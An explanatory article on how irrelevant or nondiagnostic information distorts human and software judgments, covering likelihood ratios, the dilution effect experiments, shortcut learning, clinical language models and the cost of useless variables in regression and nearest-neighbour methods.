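# Robustness of AI decision-support tools to irrelevant or nondiagnostic input data

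## What makes information irrelevant, and how it can distort a judgment

A decision-support tool is software that gives a prediction, score or recommendation to a person who makes or approves a decision. Doctors use such tools to estimate the risk of a disease, and lenders use them to score applicants. Their input nearly always contains more information than the decision needs. Psychologists have reported since the 1970s that irrelevant details can harm human judgment. People who receive such details along with strong evidence often make weaker predictions than people who receive the strong evidence alone. Researchers who work on the robustness of decision-support tools study whether software makes the same error, or related ones, when its input contains facts that should not change the answer.

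A patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and the doctor has to judge whether it is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks. The patient's record shows a high level of troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. It also lists an old diagnosis of heart failure, a knee operation, a penicillin allergy, a new address and a remark that the patient's daughter drove. In *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt*, Mokhtari, Dryver and colleagues (2015) studied 1,151 chest-pain patients at a Swedish hospital and found the syndrome in 13% of them. It was present in 78% of patients whose first troponin test was high, but in only 12% of those with known heart failure, so a history of heart failure, though it sounds relevant, did almost nothing to identify who had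 the syndrome in this group.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this difference. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | hypothesis true) ÷ P(evidence | hypothesis false)

In the Swedish data, 42% of patients with the syndrome had a raised first troponin, against roughly 2% of patients without it, a ratio of 24.9. Known heart failure has a ratio of 0.9, which is not distinguishable from 1 in these data (confidence interval 0.5 to 1.5). Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 is equally probable under either answer, so it is nondiagnostic and should not change the judgment. Evidence with any other ratio is diagnostic, strongly or weakly. Outside medicine, *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023) uses the same measure to express how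 strongly a firearms examiner's verdict supports the claim that two cartridge cases share a source.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should move a belief, and its simplest form uses odds (a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1). *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (2019) derives that form by writing the rule twice, for the probability that the patient has the disease given the test result and for the probability that the patient does not, and then dividing one by the other. The overall probability of the test result appears in both expressions and cancels, which leaves

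posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the Swedish group, 146 patients had the syndrome and 1,005 did not, so the prior odds were about 0.145 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 24.9 gives 3.6 to 1, or a probability of 78%. This necessarily matches the observed share because the ratio comes from the same patients.

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1 and a test result has a ratio of 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The daughter's car has a ratio of 1, so multiplying by it leaves the probability at 90%, and so would a hundred such facts.

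### Averaging instead of multiplying

A judge who averages the items gets a different answer. Taken alone, the test result supports a probability of 90% and the fact about the car supports 50%, so the average is 70%. Three more neutral facts lower it to 58%. The size of the drop depends on the scale. For example, averaging the logarithms of the ratios 9 and 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, after the first neutral fact. But on any reasonable scale, the neutral fact pulls the judgment towards 50%.

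In *Averaging rules and adjustment processes in Bayesian inference*, Lopes (1985) proposed that people shift their current judgment some way towards the value of each new item. A neutral item has a middling value, so it pulls the judgment towards the middle when it should leave it unchanged. The same habit can make weak evidence for the favoured answer reduce confidence in it. Starting from even odds, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 gives a probability of 90%, and a second item with a ratio of 1.5 should raise that to 93%. A judge who instead shifts towards 60%, the value of the second item alone, ends up less confident than before. In one of Lopes's experiments, students judged from samples of parts which of two repairs a milling machine needed. When two samples favoured the same repair, students moved their rating the right way 92% of the time if the stronger sample came second, but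 only 40% of the time if the weaker one did. It remains unclear how general the effect is with strictly neutral information, since the literature that *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reviews includes a failed replication.

Averaging can be the better rule when pieces of evidence overlap, because multiplying likelihood ratios is safe only if each ratio accounts for the evidence already counted. Suppose two advisers each report 90% after looking at the same X-ray. A judge who started at even odds and multiplied their ratios would reach 81 to 1, or nearly 99%, but the correct answer is the average, 90%, because both reports rest on the same evidence. *To Bayes or Not to Bayes* (Budescu and Yu, 2006) compares averaging and multiplying as models of how people pool advisers' forecasts, and its multiplying model assumes that the advisers are independent. Averaging distorts a judgment when one item is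 diagnostic, such as a test result, and the other is irrelevant, such as the make of a car.

### Three ways for an answer to go wrong

The fall from 90% to 70% is an instance of dilution, in which a judgment moves back towards the starting estimate because nondiagnostic information has been added to diagnostic information. Something similar may happen in language models, the systems behind chatbots. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant text to medical cases made all five models tested more likely to judge a case impossible to decide, at least when their step-by-step reasoning was switched off. Switching it on shrank the effect considerably. The resemblance to dilution is loose, because the models were judging whether a case contained enough information, not estimating the probability of a disease.

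Overweighting means giving a weakly diagnostic detail more influence than its likelihood ratio justifies. In the Swedish study, diabetes had a likelihood ratio of 2.4, and a quarter of the diabetic patients had acute coronary syndrome. A tool that estimated a 70% probability of the syndrome from diabetes alone would correctly raise its estimate, but by far too much.

Instability has no consistent direction. A tool might give 90% for a record with no travel details, 97% if the record mentions the daughter's car and 70% if it says the patient came by bus. Changes like these may cancel out over many records, so the tool's overall accuracy can look unaffected even though individual patients get different answers depending on how they travelled.

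Dilution and overweighting can produce identical numbers in a single case. Suppose a tool's estimate drops from 90% to 80% when somebody adds that the patient is a keen gardener. The extra sentence may have weakened the effect of the troponin result, or the tool may be counting gardening as a sign of good health. Adding the same sentence for a patient whose test results point to 10% helps to separate the explanations. If the starting odds are even, dilution would raise that patient's estimate towards 50%, whereas overweighting would lower it further.

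### Shortcuts

Some errors of this kind originate in training, when a model learns a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the matter being judged. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a network trained on pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network scored very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes swapped places, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Both features predicted the label in the training pictures, so the network could not have determined from them which one the researchers intended.

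Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. In the training data, the token had a likelihood ratio well away from 1, so relying on it was statistically sound there, but it led to errors on scans from elsewhere. Larger datasets alone do not solve this problem, because they usually contain such shortcuts too.

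### Relevance depends on what else is known

The token was informative in one set of hospitals and useless in another, and the value of ordinary clinical facts also varies with the question and the patient. Long-term research identified smoking, high blood pressure and similar risk factors as predictors of who develops heart disease. Dezman, Mattu and Body (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* and concluded that these factors help little in determining whether a patient's current chest pain comes from the heart. The factors' value depends on the patient's age. In a registry of 10,806 emergency visits that the review describes, a heavy load of risk factors (roughly four or more) had a likelihood ratio of 7.39 in patients under 40, 2.13 in patients between 40 and 65, and 1.09, which is almost uninformative, in patients over 65.

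A likelihood ratio does not change merely because a condition becomes more or less common, but *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* (2023) points out that it varies with the setting, earlier tests, and patients' age and sex. In the Swedish study, for example, pain that a doctor judged typical of a heart attack had a ratio of 4.9 for that diagnosis. Among patients whose electrocardiogram and first troponin were both normal, the ratio was 1.6, with a confidence interval that included 1. The ratio for pain typical of unstable angina, a condition in which the heart is short of blood but the muscle has not died, fell only from 5.6 to 4.7. So a designer who calls the pain history relevant or irrelevant has to specify the diagnosis in question and which tests have already come back.

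A fact that is useless alone can also become useful when combined with another. The time of a blood draw alone is no evidence of adrenal disease, but it matters when interpreting a level of the hormone cortisol, because a level that is normal at eight in the morning is suspicious at midnight. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives an extreme example in which four clusters of points lie at the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite clusters belong to the same class. Someone who knows only a point's horizontal or vertical position can do no better than chance at classifying it, but someone who knows both can classify nearly every point.

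Under Kohavi and John's strict formal definition, which *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) sets out, a feature is irrelevant only if learning its value never changes the probability of the answer, no matter which other features are already known. A feature is weakly relevant if it adds information to some subset of the other features but adds none once all of them are known. Few facts in a real medical record would certainly qualify as irrelevant, so in practice researchers rely on details that no expert would expect to matter. A tool that reacts to one of these details has probably made an error, though it may occasionally have found a connection that the researchers missed.

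### Predictive but improper

Some facts should not influence a judgment even if they help predict the outcome. In a society where wealth differs by race, an applicant's race may well correlate with default on a loan, and its likelihood ratio would then differ from 1. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still forbids American lenders to discriminate on the basis of race. Criminal courts likewise expect jurors to set aside sympathy for a defendant, whether or not the facts that arouse it correlate with innocence. A lending tool that ignores race may lose some accuracy while doing what the law requires, so a test that measures only accuracy will not detect whether a tool uses race unlawfully.

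Even after the race column is deleted, other columns, such as postcode, can carry much of the same information. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) that a US federal rule in effect since July 21, 2026 narrows the Equal Credit Opportunity Act by denying that it creates liability for practices that look neutral but fall harder on a protected group. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may disagree. The law can therefore change which information is impermissible even when the statistical relationships in the data stay the same.

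### Three kinds of tool

How irrelevant material gets into a tool depends on what input the tool accepts. The oldest kind of tool is a statistical model fitted to fixed columns of data. *An Online Tool for Nurse Triage to Evaluate Risk* (2015) describes one for chest pain, derived from 175 patients by logistic regression, which gives each column a weight and adds up the results. The analysis covered sex, age, diabetes, previous coronary disease and angina pain. The daughter's car cannot affect such a model because there is no column for it. A useless column can do harm if the developers include it and the fitting process gives it a weight by accident, but they choose the columns in advance and can inspect every weight.

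An image classifier takes in every pixel of a chest X-ray, including those that show a metal token, the edge of the bed or anything else in the frame besides the lungs. Its developers choose the type of image but have much less control over what appears in it. Even so, chest X-rays look much alike.

Language models process all the text they are given, and in hospitals that increasingly means the patient's whole chart. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, mention assistants at Stanford, Penn Medicine and Duke that let clinicians query a patient's full record. Doctors write these records for colleagues, insurers and lawyers as well as for themselves, and they type little of the text. In one analysis of 23,630 hospital notes that Cahoon and colleagues cite, the note's author had typed 18% of the words, while 46% were copied from earlier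 notes and 36% came from templates.

Copied text is irrelevant to a reader who has already seen the original. If a chart says ten times that a patient may have pneumonia, and nine of those statements are copies of the first, each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader who treats the copies as new information counts the same evidence more than once. Most of this repetition seems to do current models little harm. Cahoon and colleagues removed templated and duplicated passages, which made up 47% of the text in a sample of 1,000 patients' charts. When they compared models on the original and stripped notes in several groups of patients, the average accuracy of the extracted facts hardly changed.

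Patient records can contain irrelevant text, and software now writes some of what goes into them. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted different kinds of extra text into the records of 300 hospital admissions and had language models summarise each patient's stay. Adding summaries written by another model made the results slightly but consistently worse. Adding the same length of copied human text made little difference, which suggests that the harm came from the content of the additions rather than their length. The team also inserted a single hedged mention of a diagnosis that the record did not support. The main model repeated it in its own summary in 25% of cases when the diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it was not. The model nearly always kept the hedge, but a clinician who reviewed a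 small sample thought that most of the truly unsupported diagnoses it repeated would be likely to prompt needless tests or change the patient's care.

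## Experiments on people: the dilution effect

### Beads from a box

Some of the clearest evidence of dilution in people comes from games of chance, where the right answer can be calculated. Shanteau ran one such game in 1975, which Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2013) describe in *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration*. Box A held 70% white beads and 30% red ones, and box B held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one box, replacing each before drawing the next. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that the box was A. Their average estimate was 69.3% after two white beads. The next pair, one white and one red, lowered it to 64.0%, and another mixed pair lowered it to 60.6%.

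A mixed pair should not change the estimate, because the white bead favours box A by 7 to 3 and the red bead favours box B by the same amount, giving a combined likelihood ratio of 1. Two white beads have a ratio of about 5.4, so the correct answer was 84% throughout. Participants started too low, and each mixed pair moved their estimates about a quarter of the remaining distance to 50%, which fits the averaging habit that Lopes proposed. Troutman and Shanteau (1977) also found that neutral samples pulled estimates towards 50%, according to the literature review in *Fooling Yourself*.

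### Predicting a student's grades

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) studied the question using descriptions of people instead of beads. Participants predicted a student's grade point average, the American summary of a student's marks on a scale up to 4. Those who heard only that the student studied 3 hours a week, or 31, made bold predictions. Predictions were more moderate, sometimes much more, when participants also heard useless details such as how many plants the student kept.

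Nisbett and his co-authors explained this by proposing that people judge how closely a person resembles the outcome, adding up the features that match and subtracting those that do not. A student who studies 3 hours a week closely resembles the popular picture of a failing student. That picture does not include houseplants, so the plants count as a mismatch and weaken the prediction of bad grades. People who judge by resemblance do not ask whether good students keep any fewer plants, which they would need to know to work out a likelihood ratio.

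In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) used the same task to test whether people make the error less often when they expect to defend their answers. They had 160 undergraduates read about a student called Robert, who studied 3 hours a week in some versions and 31 in others. Some versions added that he was cheerful, that his friends thought him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and that he had never dated one person for longer than two months. The researchers told students to predict 3.0, roughly the average at their university, if they felt they had no useful information.

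The experiment depends on these details being worthless, and Tetlock and Boettger put more work into checking this than many later researchers did. They asked 45 other students to mark each of 50 candidate facts as a sign of high grades, a sign of low grades or of no value, and they used a fact as irrelevant only if at least 80% of raters called it valueless. Facts that are useless separately might mean something together, so 15 more students rated the chosen set as a whole, and they also found it uninformative. Cheerfulness might also suggest an *average* student, in which case moving a prediction towards the average would be correct. To check for this, another 40 students were given the option of calling a fact a sign of an average student. They used that option for other facts, but more than 80% of them called the chosen items uninformative.

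Such a pretest establishes what students believe is relevant, and they can be wrong. Nobody measured whether tennis players at the university had higher grades, whereas in the bead game the contents of the boxes determine the likelihood ratio. But a pretest of opinion is often the only option when the material describes a person, and it at least lets researchers show that people gave weight to facts that others like them considered worthless.

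Half of the students expected a taped interview about how they had used the information. The researchers told the other half that their answers were confidential and untraceable. The table gives the average distance between the predicted grade and 3.0, so a larger number means a more extreme prediction. It also includes students who received extra evidence that was relevant to grades, such as whether Robert found his courses boring.

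| What students learned about Robert | Confidential answers | Expected an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.575 | 0.62 |
| Hours of study and irrelevant details | 0.315 | 0.11 |
| Hours of study and evidence pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Hours of study and evidence pointing the other way | 0.175 | 0.075 |

Irrelevant details reduced the distance between students' ratings and the scale's midpoint by 45% when answers were confidential and by 82% when students expected to explain them. The pattern was almost the same in a second scenario, in which the students judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. On an 11-point scale, details such as the patient's skiing injury reduced the distance from 2.35 to 1.45 among students whose answers were confidential, and from 2.55 to 0.45 among those who expected to explain their answers.

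The irrelevant facts reduced high predictions and raised low ones to a similar degree, so on average this was dilution and not overweighting.

### Why careful thought made it worse

In the rest of the table, students who knew only Robert's hours of study were no more cautious when they expected an interview, and those with several good reasons for a bold prediction made bolder ones when they expected it. These results rule out the explanation that people who expect an interview give moderate answers because these are easier to defend.

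Tetlock and Boettger think instead that these students tried harder to use everything they had. Before making a prediction, each student spent five minutes writing down thoughts about Robert, and two coders scored the notes for how many interpretations they considered and how well they connected them. Expecting an interview raised the average score from 1.50 to 2.10 on a 7-point scale when irrelevant details were present, but made no difference when the hours of study were the only information. One student decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another took his cheerfulness for superficiality, and a third thought that he must have plenty of energy because he played sports, which would help.

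In these notes, each of the three students treated a worthless fact as evidence, which is close to overweighting, and they disagreed about its direction. A group can therefore show dilution on average even though some of its members are making a different mistake.

The statistical evidence that careful thought causes the dilution effect is weaker than the anecdotal evidence. Among students who received irrelevant details, expecting an interview correlated at −0.36 with the boldness of the grade prediction, and controlling for the complexity of their notes reduced the correlation only to −0.21. Tetlock and Boettger call the support moderate at most. In the confidential group, complexity explained little of the dilution, so effortful thought may amplify the error without causing it. The finding also does not carry over simply to software, since step-by-step reasoning reduced a loosely similar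 effect in the language models tested in *When to Stop Asking*.

### A large replication that found nothing

Each average in the table comes from only 20 students. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) repeated the basic grade experiment with 796 participants and registered their plan in advance. They varied the materials so that the result would not depend on one choice of details. Some of the details were familiar, including the student's description of himself as cheerful. They found no evidence of dilution.

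Other experiments still support the dilution effect. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies in which 2,535 participants judged the character of people who had behaved well or badly. Irrelevant details made judgments of both less extreme, though the effect was more robust for people who had behaved badly. The grade task is the most famous demonstration of dilution, but a far larger and better designed experiment did not reproduce its result, so the figures of 0.575 and 0.315 are a poor measure of the size of the human error. Highhouse and colleagues did not test accountability, and the finding that it magnifies dilution still rests largely on the small groups tested in 1989.

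### Do people assume that the details matter?

The dilution effect may arise from how people interpret conversation rather than from how they combine evidence. Speakers ordinarily mention things because they are relevant, so a participant who reads that Robert plays tennis may reasonably assume that the psychologist had a reason for saying so. The participant may then look for that reason and become less sure of the prediction after failing to find it. On this view, the experimenter misleads participants by including an irrelevant detail that they sensibly assume is relevant.

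In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, Igou and Bless (2005) tested the idea with descriptions of a product. Irrelevant information diluted participants' judgments under normal conditions, but not when the researchers had warned them that some of the information might be irrelevant. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, describes a later study by Tetlock and others in which dilution also disappeared when participants learned that the facts about a person had been selected at random.

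Other evidence counts against the explanation that people dilute because they mistakenly believe everything on the page matters. If that were the cause, instructions should be enough to prevent it. Tetlock and Boettger had already told their students that they might or might not find the information useful, and the students diluted anyway. In three experiments with 259 participants, Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, found that explicit instructions to separate relevant from irrelevant facts did not reduce dilution. It disappeared only when people actively removed the irrelevant facts before judging.

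Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to present evidence so that it did not seem to come from the experimenter. They gave 185 people a summary of a Paris court case about a fatal assault. A reliable witness's testimony that the defendant had threatened the victim raised the average belief in his guilt from 59% to 66%. Another group was also given an unreliable witness's testimony that the defendant walked with long strides and wore bright clothes, and their average belief in his guilt barely changed, from 63% to 61%. Dilution also appeared when the same statements were given without naming a witness.

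In a second experiment, Madsen and colleagues swapped the witnesses and asked 100 people how convinced a juror would be. Irrelevant testimony from an unreliable witness lowered the estimate from 72% to 64%, whereas irrelevant testimony from a reliable one had no significant effect. The researchers infer that the source's credibility determines whether dilution occurs. But when the reliable witness described the clothes, the unreliable one had to report the threats, and this testimony had already lowered the estimate from 64% to 56%, so there was no strong evidence of guilt left to dilute. The court setting also doesn't fully rule out the conversational account, because readers may expect lawyers to call witnesses for a reason.

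Experiments with pictures avoid the problem better, because conversational habits can hardly explain errors in judging a face. Hotaling and colleagues showed 19 students faces that a computer had blended from those of two men, the heads of the imaginary Jones and Smith families, and asked which family each face belonged to. They blended the top and bottom halves separately, so that one half might strongly resemble Jones and the other only weakly. Students were less accurate with a strong and a weak half together than with the strong half alone, even though the weak half favoured the same answer and should have helped. The loss was greater when the researchers moved the halves apart on the screen.

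The face results are also hard to explain by simple averaging, which predicts that two equally weak halves should give the same accuracy as one. People answered more accurately with two. Hotaling and colleagues therefore propose that people gather evidence in a series of glances. Each glance falls on the top half, the bottom half or the whole face, and moves the viewer a step towards one family until there is enough evidence to decide. Glances at the weak half lead towards the wrong family more often, and they replace glances at the strong half. When the halves are together, people more often take in the whole face at once and lose less accuracy.

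The conversational account probably explains part of the dilution effect with written descriptions, where a warning or a random selection has sometimes removed the effect, but this account cannot fully explain dilution.

### Resemblance can push the other way

According to the similarity account, irrelevant details weaken a judgment by making a person resemble a category less. This account therefore predicts, unlike averaging, that details that increase the resemblance will strengthen the judgment. Peters and Rothbart (2000) found this in the two experiments of *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. Irrelevant details weakened the prediction, left it unchanged or made it more extreme, depending on how typical they were of the category.

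A detail can be typical of a group and still be worthless as evidence. If most students who fail their exams like pizza, but liking pizza is equally common among successful students, the likelihood ratio is 1. A person who only checks whether liking pizza fits their idea of a failing student will still feel a little surer that the student will fail. Peters and Rothbart conclude that the original experiments produced dilution because the details they used fitted the category badly.

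The dilution effect also depends on the kind of irrelevant information. Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward Individual Group Members*, studied how people's attitude to a political party affects their willingness to vote for one of its candidates. Irrelevant information about the candidate weakened this link more when it was of a type that usually helps in judging people. The details most likely to distort a judgment may therefore be those that seem useful, such as a history of heart failure in a patient with chest pain.

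These findings make it risky to assume that people have a single tendency to dilute their judgments. A researcher who picks details at random will mostly pick ones that do not resemble the category, and these will weaken judgments. Stereotypical details may strengthen judgments, even though they are just as uninformative.

### Which of the two judgments is wrong?

Most of these experiments compare people who have the irrelevant details with people who do not, and treat the second group's judgments as accurate. But nobody knows the true average grade of students who study 3 hours a week, so the prediction of 0.575 below the mean might be too extreme and the diluted prediction closer to the true average.

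Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption in *A dilution effect without dilution*, using five experiments in which every judgment had an objectively correct answer. They found the usual gap between the two conditions, but participants judged the combination of diagnostic and nondiagnostic evidence fairly accurately and overestimated the diagnostic item when they saw it alone. An earlier version of the work, *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, used simple visual stimuli and asked people to state likelihood ratios directly, with the same result.

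The researchers attribute this result to people filling in missing information. Someone who sees only one feature of an object that normally has two may unconsciously assume that the hidden feature agrees with the visible one, and so count evidence they don't have. Showing the second feature, even a neutral one, stops this guessing and lowers the judgment to its proper level.

Deleting irrelevant facts will improve people's judgments if they combine evidence badly, but will make them overconfident if they overrate a lone piece of evidence. In the first case, the participants in Kemmelmeier's experiments who crossed out such facts were right to do so. Kemmelmeier's result shows only that the gap closed, so it does not settle whether judgments improved or became overconfident.

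Sanborn and colleagues' explanation does not fit the bead game. After two white beads, participants answered 69%, well below the correct 84%. They had therefore underrated the strong evidence from the start, and the mixed pairs increased their error. Two different mistakes can evidently produce the same gap. Researchers can tell them apart only when both versions of the problem have a known correct answer, and most studies that use descriptions of people have none.

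### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

Doctors and investigators rarely receive all their evidence at once, and studies disagree about whether dilution occurs when people revise a judgment as each item arrives. LaBella and Koehler (2004) used an urn task like the one in which Troutman and Shanteau had reported dilution. According to *Fooling Yourself*, LaBella and Koehler's participants largely ignored neutral evidence when they revised their beliefs step by step, so the effect did not recur. Hotaling and colleagues nonetheless list the same paper among the replications of dilution, which suggests that its results varied with how the evidence was presented.

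*Fooling Yourself* reports a new experiment with 379 participants at the University of Siena. One version was a story about thefts in a small town, with two suspects. In each of ten rounds, participants received a clue and moved a slider to show how likely they thought each suspect was to be guilty. They earned more for accuracy. They knew in advance that a clue would name the real thief 45% of the time and the innocent suspect 30% of the time, so each clue that named a suspect had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The remaining 25% of clues described some detail of the investigation and named neither suspect, so their likelihood ratio was 1.

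A second version replaced the story with coloured balls drawn from an urn. White balls were equally common in each possible urn, so drawing one gave no evidence about which urn was in use. This is a purer test than Shanteau's mixed pairs, where two pieces of real evidence had to cancel out. A third version kept the story but replaced each neutral clue with a message that there was no new information.

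Many participants responded to neutral clues by moving the slider to exactly 50%, discarding everything they had learned so far. The researchers tested which of four rules best fitted each person's answers. A rule that resets to 50% after neutral evidence but otherwise weighs clues sensibly was the best fit for 36.7% of people who read the story, 21.6% of those who saw balls and 8.9% of those who received the explicit messages. The resets also seem to have lasted, since people in the story version responded to the next informative clue, on average, roughly as if they were starting from 50% rather than returning to their earlier belief.

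The averages in older studies could hide the same mixture. If a third of a group lowers its estimates to 50% and everyone else's stay the same, the group's average moves a third of the way to 50%, even though no participant averaged the clues. Even in the story version, the largest group of participants, 46.9%, followed a rule that correctly gives neutral clues no weight.

People also moved the slider after a message saying that there was no new information. They did so 62% of the time, and the average change over all such rounds was 5 percentage points, compared with 14 after a neutral clue in the story. Some of the apparent effect of irrelevant details is therefore ordinary inconsistency, which would go unnoticed without this comparison. *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making* likewise reports that more irrelevant information made people's choices slower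 and less accurate. The pattern of fast and slow errors was consistent with more guessing, which resembles instability more than dilution.

To estimate how many extra clues resets might require, the Siena researchers simulated investigators who keep collecting clues until they are 95% sure of one suspect. The typical investigator needed 74 clues with the reset habits of people who read neutral clues, and 42 with the habits of people who received the explicit messages. A simulated investigator who followed Bayes' rule needed 40. The researchers had to assume that habits seen over ten rounds in a laboratory would continue for dozens more, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

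### Auditors and the value of experience

The dilution effect has also been found in financial auditors, the best-studied experts in this research. Auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate, and they read a good deal about the company that has no bearing on that question. Experience might have taught them what to ignore, whereas students and online volunteers have little practice at the judgments researchers ask of them. But in experiments by Hackenbrack (1992) and by Hoffman and Patton (1997), auditors lowered their estimates of the risk of fraud when irrelevant information accompanied the warning signs. An auditor who underestimates that risk may check too little.

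Most participants in this early work were "seniors", a fairly junior rank in an audit firm. Shelton (1999), in *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence in Auditor Judgment*, compared their judgments of whether a company was likely to stay in business with those of managers and partners, the most experienced people in a firm. Perry (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, summarises Shelton's study and three others as showing that irrelevant information about a client dilutes auditors' judgments, especially those of the less experienced. Experienced auditors therefore seem less susceptible to dilution, but years of practice may not be the reason. Firms promote some seniors and lose others, and those who become partners may have been better judges all along.

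Accountability matters in practice for auditors because they have to justify their conclusions to superiors. In *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, Favere-Marchesi and Pincus found dilution among internal auditors, who work for the organisation they examine. Accountability affected how often dilution occurred and how large it was, but how high up the organisation the auditor had to report made no significant difference.

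Audit researchers have become more interested in dilution as more data has become available. Eilifsen (2017), in *Mitigating the dilution effect in auditors judgments using a frequency response mode*, cites a warning by Brown-Liburd, Issa and Lombardi (2016) that attention to irrelevant information could greatly limit the benefit of using big data in audits. The remedy in Eilifsen's title is to have auditors answer in frequencies, such as how many of 100 similar companies would have a problem. Time pressure may also help. Perry notes that auditors' judgments are diluted less when they have to hurry, which fits Tetlock and Boettger's evidence that useless details distorted judgments most when people tried hardest to find a use for them.

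## What theory predicts for statistical models and language models

### The case for formulas

One long-standing argument implies that a statistical tool should not dilute evidence. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula, and the formula did at least as well in every one. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface to the book, which cites a later analysis of 136 such studies, where clinicians' informal judgment was more accurate in no more than 5%.

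Dawes, Faust and Meehl explained this in 1989 partly by how formulas treat useless information. Fitting a formula to past cases gives each variable a weight that reflects how well it predicted the outcome, so a useless variable should get a weight near zero. The formula then applies the same weights to every case, while a tired clinician may judge two identical cases differently.

Formulas also add up evidence, whereas people often seem to average it. A logistic regression adds evidence on the scale of the logarithm of the odds, where a fact with a likelihood ratio of 1 contributes zero. Adding any number of such facts to a test result leaves the total unchanged, because the formula doesn't divide by the number of items.

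In *Data integration in legal evaluations*, Faust (1989) concluded that more data does not necessarily make clinicians more accurate, and that even formulas that just add variables together almost always do at least as well as clinicians. Such a formula cannot give a useless variable a low weight. Its success probably comes from applying one rule consistently and from someone choosing sensible variables beforehand.

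The case for fitted formulas depends on fitting to give a useless variable a weight near zero, which it often fails to do when data are limited.

### What useless columns cost a regression

Linear regression predicts a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital, as a weighted sum of the columns in a table. It uses the weights that give the smallest squared error on past cases. The last digit of a patient's phone number has a true weight of zero, but in any finite sample it will correlate slightly with length of stay by chance, so the fitted model will give it a nonzero weight.

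Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives the average cost of such errors when the columns follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero. Call the number of past cases n, the number of columns p, and the variance of whatever the columns cannot predict the noise variance. The expected extra squared error on a new case is then

extra error = noise variance × p ÷ (n − p − 1)

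Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, prove this in a few lines. The errors in the fitted weights depend on the noise variance and on the inverse of a matrix that records how the columns vary together in the sample. The average of that inverse over all possible samples of size n is the inverse of the columns' true covariance matrix divided by n − p − 1. Each of the p columns therefore contributes the noise variance divided by n − p − 1.

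With 100 past cases, 5 columns add squared error equal to 5 ÷ 94, or about 5%, of the noise variance, and 50 columns add 50 ÷ 49, or about 102%. If only the first 5 columns are useful, the other 45 nearly double the model's total squared error. With 1,000 past cases, 50 columns add only about 5%, so useless columns mainly harm tools built from small samples.

Real data will usually produce larger errors than the formula predicts. Mourtada proves that, whatever distribution the columns follow, a method that assumes nothing about the true weights cannot guarantee an expected extra error below the noise variance times p ÷ (n − p + 1). In the example with 50 columns, that minimum is 98% of the noise variance, so normally distributed columns are almost the easiest case. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulations show that the formula also understates the error in small samples when the columns contain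 many extreme values.

This mistake is a form of overweighting. If a model happens to give the phone digit a positive weight, it will predict a longer stay for every patient whose number ends in 9. Refitting the model on another 100 patients might reverse the sign, which would make the tool unstable: a patient's prediction would change from one version to the next in no consistent direction. Ordinary regression does not dilute the useful columns, however, because their weights are still correct on average.

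### Distances fill up with noise

Some tools, such as the nearest-neighbour method, have no weights to fit. This method finds the past patients who most resemble a new patient and reports what share of them had the disease. Every input counts equally towards the resemblance, so the method cannot ignore a useless one.

Suppose that only one test matters. Past patient A has exactly the same result as the new patient, and past patient B differs by 3 standard deviations, so B's squared distance is larger by 9. The table also has d irrelevant columns, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. The squared difference between two patients on one of these columns has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8, so together the columns add 2d to the squared distance on average, with a standard deviation of √(8d). With 50 columns, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 20, so this noise can easily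 outweigh the true gap of 9. The difference between A's and B's noisy distances has a standard deviation of about 24, so B looks like the closer match about 36% of the time.

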